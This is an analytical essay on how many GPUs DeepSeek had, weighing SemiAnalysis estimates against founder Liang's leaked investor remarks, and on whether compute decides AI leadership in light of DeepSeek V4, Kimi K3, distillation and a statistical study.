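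An hour's rent covers only a tiny part of a GPU's working life. The 20,000 H100s and H800s in SemiAnalysis's estimate could supply 175 million GPU-hours a year, and V3 used 1.6% of that. SemiAnalysis's own cost estimates imply a price for the run that is similar to the one DeepSeek reported, though lower. If the $944 million in operating costs covers four years, owning and running the 60,000 GPUs for that time costs about $2.5 billion, or $1.21 per GPU-hour. At that rate, V3 would have cost $3.4 million.

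It is less clear what the rest of the fleet was used for. According to Patel and colleagues, DeepSeek and High-Flyer used it for research, inference and trading as well as training. Cunningham, whose work on DeepSeek's Huawei chips is discussed below, estimates that the final run may take a fifth or less of the computing used to develop a model. Five times V3's GPU hours is only 8% of what 20,000 GPUs could provide in a year, and DeepSeek had far fewer users to serve before R1 came out. This is mild evidence that the fleet was smaller than SemiAnalysis thought, or that much of it had arrived only recently. Patel and colleagues reply that every large AI company owns many more GPUs than it uses in one run, because gathering them in one place is difficult.

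### One estimate, many repetitions

The 50,000 figure is older than the January post. In November 2024 Patel wrote on X that DeepSeek had "over 50k Hopper GPUs". Two months later Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s. Stratechery guessed that Wang was repeating Patel's post, and heise also suspected that he had confused the H100 with the whole Hopper generation. If so, the mistake doubled DeepSeek's apparent computing power. Wang did not name a source, so he may have had his own information.

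Other reports add no evidence. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek might not be as disruptive as claimed* relied entirely on SemiAnalysis, and changed "access to" 50,000 GPUs into a fleet that DeepSeek "has". Slashdot summarised a Financial Times article that quoted Patel on the $500 million. A reader of all these reports could easily think several investigators had reached the same number.

DeepSeek may have had access to more GPUs than it owned. Patel and colleagues said that DeepSeek shared the machines with High-Flyer and that they were in several locations, but did not say how many belonged to each company. They referred readers to the Accelerator Model, a product that SemiAnalysis sells to clients, for the method.

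SemiAnalysis usually follows orders through the supply chain, which probably works less well for DeepSeek than for Google. Google has a few known suppliers that build chips to its design, while Nvidia sells the same H20 to many Chinese customers. By SemiAnalysis's count, Nvidia had made more than a million H20s in nine months. DeepSeek's 30,000 would be at most 3% of them, which is believable, but production totals cannot show who bought the chips. The H100s are even harder to trace because the United States had banned their sale to China. According to heise, they came from unofficial resellers on the grey market.

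Stratechery doubted that DeepSeek had any H100s. DeepSeek's engineers had reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 for managing communication between chips. This takes a lot of work and makes sense only if the links are slow. With H100s, Stratechery argued, DeepSeek would probably have built a larger cluster and avoided this work. The argument is convincing about the chips that trained V3, but less so about whether DeepSeek had H100s elsewhere. The company would have had good reason not to mention banned chips in a public paper.

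The number of H20s is also somewhat doubtful. In July 2025, *DeepSeek Debrief* (Zhou, Kourabi and Patel, 2025) described DeepSeek as serving R1 with "limited inference compute resources". Its users waited many seconds for the first word, while other companies ran the same model with much shorter delays. Zhou and colleagues thought DeepSeek was deliberately saving its compute for research. But the H20 is good at inference and relatively poor at training, so a company with 30,000 of them had little reason to keep its users waiting. Some of the chips may never have arrived, because the US government began requiring export licences for the H20 in April 2025.

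### The founder's own figure

The only other detailed figure comes indirectly from DeepSeek's founder, Liang. On 20 May 2026 he answered questions in an online meeting with investors in the company's first outside funding round. Zhang, in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, reported on minutes of the meeting that the business news service Yicai had seen. According to the minutes, DeepSeek had computing resources equal to about 20,000 Nvidia "H-series" GPUs, and most of the hardware had arrived in the preceding two months.

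Neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed the transcript, and Bloomberg could not verify it. However, Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, reported that DeepSeek suspended its next funding round partly because Liang was frustrated by the online reports of his comments. A founder would be less likely to react this way to a pure invention, so the meeting and the leak are probably real, though some numbers in the transcript may still be wrong.

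Linas worked from an English transcription of the audio checked against the Chinese text, which reduces the risk of a mistranslation. Errors still get through, though, and a transcriber could mishear a number as easily as a name. In the selected answers published by the newsletter The Low Down, an investor asks about a coding agent at "the MILES/office level". The editors explain "MILES" as DeepSeek's own training software, but the investor more likely said "Mythos" and "Opus", the names of two Anthropic models.

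It is also unclear which chip Liang meant. Digital Citizen's *DeepSeek CEO Says Huawei’s AI Hardware Can Replace NVIDIA Racks* reports 20,000 H100s, while Yicai reports "H-series" chips, which could include the H20. If Liang meant H20s, DeepSeek had the arithmetic power of only 3,000 H100s, which seems too little for a company that had just released a much larger model, V4. He more likely meant H100s or H800s.

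### Can both counts be true?

SemiAnalysis's 50,000 Hoppers are equivalent to 24,500 H100s, which explains much of the apparent conflict with the figure of 20,000. The timing is harder to reconcile. If most of the 20,000 arrived in the spring of 2026, DeepSeek had the equivalent of fewer than 10,000 H100s before then. More than a year earlier, SemiAnalysis had credited it with about two and a half times that number.

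If Nvidia never delivered the H20s, SemiAnalysis's estimate falls only to 20,000 GPUs. Removing the H100s as well leaves the 10,000 H800s, which is close to what Liang's statement allows. In that case, SemiAnalysis would have been right only about the H800s, which DeepSeek has acknowledged using.

It is at least as likely that the two figures describe different things. SemiAnalysis counted every GPU DeepSeek had access to, including High-Flyer's. Liang was speaking to people who were buying shares in DeepSeek, and may have counted only the GPUs that company owned or controlled. His total would then exclude High-Flyer's older machines and consist mostly of new purchases. Liang also had reasons to keep the number low. He was telling investors that DeepSeek achieved comparable results with about a twentieth of the American labs' computing power, and a state-backed fund was among them. He was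 also unlikely to disclose any smuggled H100s the company owned.

The evidence doesn't show which explanation is correct. SemiAnalysis's total is best treated as an upper estimate of the number of GPUs DeepSeek could use in early 2025. Even on the low reading, DeepSeek could have had several times the 2,048 GPUs that trained V3, in addition to High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s.

### Official statements and Huawei's chips

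No government has published a count. In June 2025 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had obtained large volumes of H100s, but did not give a number. Nvidia responded that, according to its own review, DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. The official's statement supports the most disputed part of SemiAnalysis's estimate, but the official gave no evidence that outsiders can examine.

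Liang also reportedly said that DeepSeek had been allocated about 16,000 accelerators from the Chinese company Huawei, equal to some 4,000 of Nvidia's newer B-series GPUs. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, found this four-to-one ratio reasonable for inference but too generous to Huawei for training, where a top Nvidia chip delivers eight to ten times as much as a Huawei chip. He did not test Liang's total of 20,000. A B-series GPU does a little more than twice the arithmetic of an H100, so at Liang's ratio the Huawei chips would equal about 9,000 H100s. If Liang counted them in his total, they could account for nearly half of it and for much of the hardware that had just arrived.

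DeepSeek's next expansion also relies on Huawei. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) cites people familiar with the plan as saying that the company intends to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in a data centre it is building there. Cunningham estimates that it takes about five of these to match the raw computing power of one GB300, among the most powerful Nvidia chips of 2026, so the cluster would equal about 32,000 GB300s in theory and roughly half as many in actual training. Huawei was not due to release the 950DT until late 2026.

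## Does DeepSeek's success count against the claim that compute decides leadership?

DeepSeek's success disproves the strongest version of the claim, that only compute matters. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that a lab needs a great deal of compute to lead for long. DeepSeek and other Chinese labs have come within months of the best American models, probably with a tenth of the computing power or less. But they have mostly matched what American labs had already built.

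### Rich or poor?

DeepSeek was GPU rich by SemiAnalysis's 2023 threshold of 20,000 GPUs. SemiAnalysis estimated that it had 50,000 Hopper GPUs, and even the low estimate, 10,000 H800s at DeepSeek and 10,000 A100s at High-Flyer, just reaches the threshold. Patel and colleagues put DeepSeek's staff at only about 150, and its job advertisements promised access to tens of thousands of GPUs without usage limits. Fifty thousand GPUs would be more than 300 per employee, the sort of ratio the 2023 post expected at the richest labs.

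DeepSeek was GPU poor compared with American rivals that had clusters of more than 100,000 GPUs. This comparison matters more because leadership depends on how much compute competitors have. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) uses "compute-poor" for labs with about a tenth of the leaders' compute. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as DeepSeek's Chinese competitors MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

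### How DeepSeek saved compute

DeepSeek did much of what Patel and Nishball had told the GPU poor to do in their 2023 post, whether or not anyone at the company had read it. It trained V3 on well over the 10 trillion tokens they recommended. V3 is also a mixture-of-experts model, in which a small "gating" network chooses which parts of the model, the "experts", handle each token. A dense model of the same size would need 18 times as much arithmetic for the same text, though it would probably be a better model.

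DeepSeek also trained V3 to predict several tokens ahead, which improves what the model learns from each passage. The component that makes these predictions can also draft tokens for speculative decoding, which the post also recommends. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, describe engineers using it this way with a later DeepSeek model.

Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in May 2024, saves memory. While a model writes an answer, it keeps a set of numbers for every earlier token in the conversation. This store, the KV cache, grows with the conversation and fills the GPU's memory. DeepSeek's method keeps one compressed entry per token and reconstructs the rest when needed. Patel and colleagues put the reduction at about 93.3%, so the same memory can hold roughly 15 times as much conversation and one GPU can serve more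 users. But Chen, Choudhari and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos* that the version of the method that models use when writing can take up to 3.4 times as much arithmetic per token. The extra arithmetic is worthwhile when memory is the bottleneck, as it usually is in a chat.

According to Patel and colleagues, a whole team spent several months and many GPU-hours developing the method. A lab therefore needs compute to run the experiments that lead to compute-saving methods.

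### SemiAnalysis's defence

In January 2025 Patel and colleagues argued that DeepSeek's results were consistent with the importance of compute. Their argument has three premises:

1. The compute needed for a given level of ability falls about fourfold a year, so a later lab can match an older model cheaply.
2. Reasoning was a new method, and small amounts of compute still brought large gains.
3. Labs spend what they save on larger models, so efficiency does not reduce the demand for compute.

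The fourfold rate would be wrong if later labs needed nearly as much compute as the pioneers to match them. V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4, used about a sixth of its compute and was clearly better, which fits the rate well. GPT-4o fits less well. *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, a SemiAnalysis post by Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), gave V3 94.1 points and GPT-4o 95.5 on a combination of four benchmarks. GPT-4o was only seven months older, and at a fourfold annual rate the compute needed falls by a factor of just 2.2 in that time. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's compute. Epoch AI's speculative guess for o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI probably built on GPT-4o, is 4 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, or 12 times V3's total. Even the tenfold annual rate suggested by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would explain less than a factor of four over seven months. If the guess is roughly right,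 DeepSeek was several times more efficient than the general trend would predict.

Patel and colleagues inferred from the premise about reasoning that followers would take longer to catch up once the leaders learned to spend more on the new method. SemiAnalysis's own measurements show the opposite. Cloutier and colleagues divided the history of language models into three eras and timed how long open-weight models took to match the first closed model of each. Matching took about 17 months for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 8.5 months for o1-preview, and between 4.8 and 6 months for the first models good at working as agents, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The early gains in reasoning do seem to have been easy, since R1 started only 12 points behind o1-preview, while the gap at the start of the previous era was 36 points. But the next method was just as easy to copy. This measure is limited because the leaders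 had released better models by the time anyone matched the first one.

The leading labs have kept increasing their compute budgets as methods improved, which is consistent with the premise about spending. Anthropic's draft prospectus showed about $518 billion in commitments for compute and infrastructure over the coming years, according to SecondSource (2026), a newsletter relaying a Reuters report. Much of that will go on serving customers, and more spending does not guarantee a better model, as xAI and Google have found.

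Even if all three premises are true, they explain only how a lab with less compute catches up. They are compatible with almost any cheap model that arrives late. A lab with far less compute than its rivals could refute the conclusion only by taking the lead and keeping it for a while.

### "The only thing that matters"

In July 2025 Zhou and colleagues wrote that in AI "the only thing that matters is compute". Much of their evidence was about how DeepSeek served R1. DeepSeek processed many users' requests in very large batches, which lowers the cost of each token but makes users wait longer. Microsoft's cloud charged two and a half times as much for the same model and began answering 25 seconds sooner. DeepSeek also limited the context window, the amount of text a model can consider at once, to 64,000 tokens. That was among the smallest of any major provider and too short for work on large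 codebases.

These choices left more chips for research, and other companies could serve the models because the weights were open. Usage on those companies' servers grew nearly twentyfold within about five months, while DeepSeek's own share fell. This is good evidence that a lab short of compute loses customers, but it is little evidence about the quality of the models. Zhou and colleagues thought export controls had hurt China's ability to serve models more than its ability to train them.

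They then compared DeepSeek with Anthropic, which was also short of compute. Claude 4 Sonnet had slowed by 40% since its launch, to about 45 tokens a second, and comparable OpenAI and Google models ran much faster. Yet Anthropic's models had ranked first for over a year on the coding application Cursor, whose usage Zhou and colleagues called the "ultimate eval". The example was meant to support the claim that only compute matters, but if that were true, OpenAI or Google should have ranked first. Anthropic had concentrated on coding, and Claude needed less than a third as many words as Gemini 2.5 Pro or R1.

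Anthropic's example gives the GPU poor little encouragement, though. Anthropic had too few chips to meet demand for its products, but it was not short of them compared with most other labs, and it was about to receive more than half a million of Amazon's Trainium chips. Its strength in coding lasted. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* describes a near-consensus among insiders that Anthropic had pulled ahead by late 2025 and early 2026. Good models brought in revenue that helped pay for compute, so compute and model quality are linked partly because better models help labs get more compute.

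Patel also gives methods more credit in Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, where he argues that the biggest gains come from designing models, software and chips together, and that DeepSeek shaped V3's experts to suit Nvidia's Hopper GPUs.

### The Chinese models of 2026

The strongest evidence against the claim that compute decides leadership came a year later. The estimates below for the Chinese models apply the usual formula to the parameters used per token.

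| Model | Released | Parameters per token | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | undisclosed | undisclosed | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | undisclosed | undisclosed | 4.6 × 10²⁶ |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 2026 | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 104 billion | 35 trillion (assumed) | 2.2 × 10²⁵ |

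V4-Pro used less than half of GPT-4's compute. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the model beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro on standard reasoning tests but fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. DeepSeek concluded that it was three to six months behind the frontier. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% of the arithmetic per token and 10% of the memory cache that DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, needed.

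Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI, a Chinese startup with roughly 300 employees, came closer. Days before its release, SemiAnalysis had written that Chinese labs were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier", according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. K3 then ranked third on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It also placed second on an index by the testing firm Vals AI and first in a ranking of web-interface coding, according to Interconnects' *Kimi K3*.

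Moonshot has not disclosed how much text it trained on. Cunningham assumed 35 trillion tokens, the figure for another Chinese model, and estimated 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, slightly more than the formula gives. If that is about right, Moonshot nearly reached the 2026 frontier with about as much compute as OpenAI used for GPT-4, and about a twentieth of what xAI used for Grok-3.

Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said that the company "didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute" and had to focus on research and efficiency, as quoted in Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). Moonshot claims that K3's design and training methods turn compute into ability 2.5 times as efficiently as K2's. One of these changes lets each layer of the network draw selectively on the outputs of earlier layers. In Moonshot's experiments, it matched a standard design with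 20% less training compute, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. Patel conceded that a small, talented team with strong research could make up for much of the compute deficit. He added that Chinese companies can easily rent GPUs abroad, so the deficit may be smaller than one would expect from the export rules.

K3 is probably weaker than its rankings suggest. It scored higher than Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' own set of tests, but SemiAnalysis's staff still preferred Fable for daily work. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, also thought K3 did better on benchmarks than in practice, and noted that its preliminary score on Epoch AI's capabilities index was exactly on the Chinese trend line. K3 also isn't especially cheap to use. Artificial Analysis put its average cost per task at $0.94, against $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

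### How much comes from distillation?

Some of the Chinese labs' efficiency may come from their competitors' models. Patel and colleagues believed that DeepSeek had trained partly on the outputs of OpenAI's models, and Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing the same with Claude's. If this practice, known as distillation, explains most of their success, then that success still depends largely on the compute used to train the leaders' models.

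Epoch AI considered three ways a lab might overcome a tenfold disadvantage in compute: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. It doubted that the first two would favour the poorer lab, because richer labs can run more experiments, pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, and read Chinese papers as easily as Chinese labs read theirs. Distillation does favour the follower. A 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers scored 94.3% on a mathematics test, close to R1's 97.3%. A 1.5-billion-parameter version scored 33.8% on a set of hard science questions, less than half of R1's score. Epoch AI guesses, without much confidence, that distillation reduces the compute a lab needs several-fold, but not tenfold. The follower must still run its own reinforcement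 learning, and the leaders can keep their best models private.

Distillation looks like a minor factor in K3's results. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, wrote that they "seem impossible to explain through distillation alone", and Interconnects wrote that distillation's contribution was relatively small at most. Both are informed opinions about what distillation can achieve, formed without seeing Moonshot's training data.

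### The gap that remains

Epoch AI reports that every model at the frontier of its capabilities index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. After K3, Interconnects put the gap at three to five months, and in mid-November 2026 the top three labs were still American.

A seven-month lag is shorter than compute alone would predict. If the compute needed for a given ability falls fourfold a year, a lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute should need about 20 months to match them, or a year at Amodei's tenfold rate. The Chinese labs must therefore be making up a further factor of roughly 2.5 to 4.5 in other ways. Distillation or better methods could account for much of it. Interconnects also points out that Chinese labs have had fewer users to serve, so more of their compute can go to training.

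According to the unconfirmed minutes described by Zhang, DeepSeek's founder, Liang, told investors that all the differences in talent, models and applications came from differences in computing power. He put DeepSeek 12 to 18 months behind, a wider gap than most outside estimates. He said the largest American models use about 800 billion parameters per token. Training one on the same amount of text as V4-Pro would take 16 times as much compute, and Liang said DeepSeek could not afford it even if it spent all its new funding on chips.

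He was less consistent in other answers, where he attributed part of the gap to data and time. In the translation published by The Low Down, he says that DeepSeek lags in post-training mainly because it lacks high-quality labelled data, and that the pace of improvement "isn't set by money or cards". About half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data. American labs had started earlier, and he expected China to handle the problem fairly well within a year.

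DeepSeek's finances support his main point better. High-Flyer was the company's only funder until May 2026, when DeepSeek closed its first outside round, worth more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) including Liang's own contribution. DeepSeek would have had less reason to raise so much if it thought clever methods were enough, although the money can also pay for staff and data. The round is equal to about 1.4% of Anthropic's commitments. Chow and Chen report in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China's AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model* that DeepSeek warned it could serve only limited numbers of V4 requests until Huawei shipped more of its new systems. Semafor's *Chinese tech grapples with compute shortage* reports that Moonshot, which had pieced together capacity from several cloud companies to develop K3, wants more advanced Nvidia chips for its next model.

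Chinese chips may not relieve the shortage soon. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

### Measuring compute against methods

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the two statistically. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their training compute and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. They then fitted this equation:

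log-odds of the score = constant + *b* × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The period effect captures methods that spread through the whole industry, and the developer effect captures what one company does better than others. The remainder is specific to a single model. Mertens and colleagues estimated *b* at 0.79, so ten times the compute would raise a score of 50% to about 69%.

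Across all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the variation in performance and developer effects about 14%. Nearly half was specific to individual models. Compute mattered more at the frontier. The best score rose from 30.2% in the first period (Llama 2) to 84.6% in the last (GPT-4.5), an increase of 2.5 in log-odds. Greater compute added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and developer effects 0.3, while GPT-4.5's inefficient use of compute subtracted 1.3. Mertens and colleagues concluded that compute accounts for 80–90% of performance at the frontier, and that labs without superior access to it are likely to fall behind there.

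Mertens and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, the lowest figure for any of the ten major companies, compared with 60.5 for Microsoft. But this is an average over all of DeepSeek's models in the sample. Their coefficients for only the larger models of major developers imply that DeepSeek was about seven times as efficient as Meta and about as efficient as Google.

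The frontier result depends on an uncertain estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute. Mertens and colleagues assumed about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOPs, nearly nine times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3. If the true figure were a tenth of what they assumed, compute's contribution would fall from 2.9 to 2.1, which is still most of the improvement. Compute also remained the largest factor when they excluded the proprietary models whose compute figures came from outside estimates.

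A bigger limitation is that Mertens and colleagues excluded reasoning models, because they had no data on the compute these models use while answering. R1 is therefore missing, and the sample ends before V4 and K3. When they added ten reasoning models as a check, progress at the frontier depended less on scale, though scale was still the largest factor.
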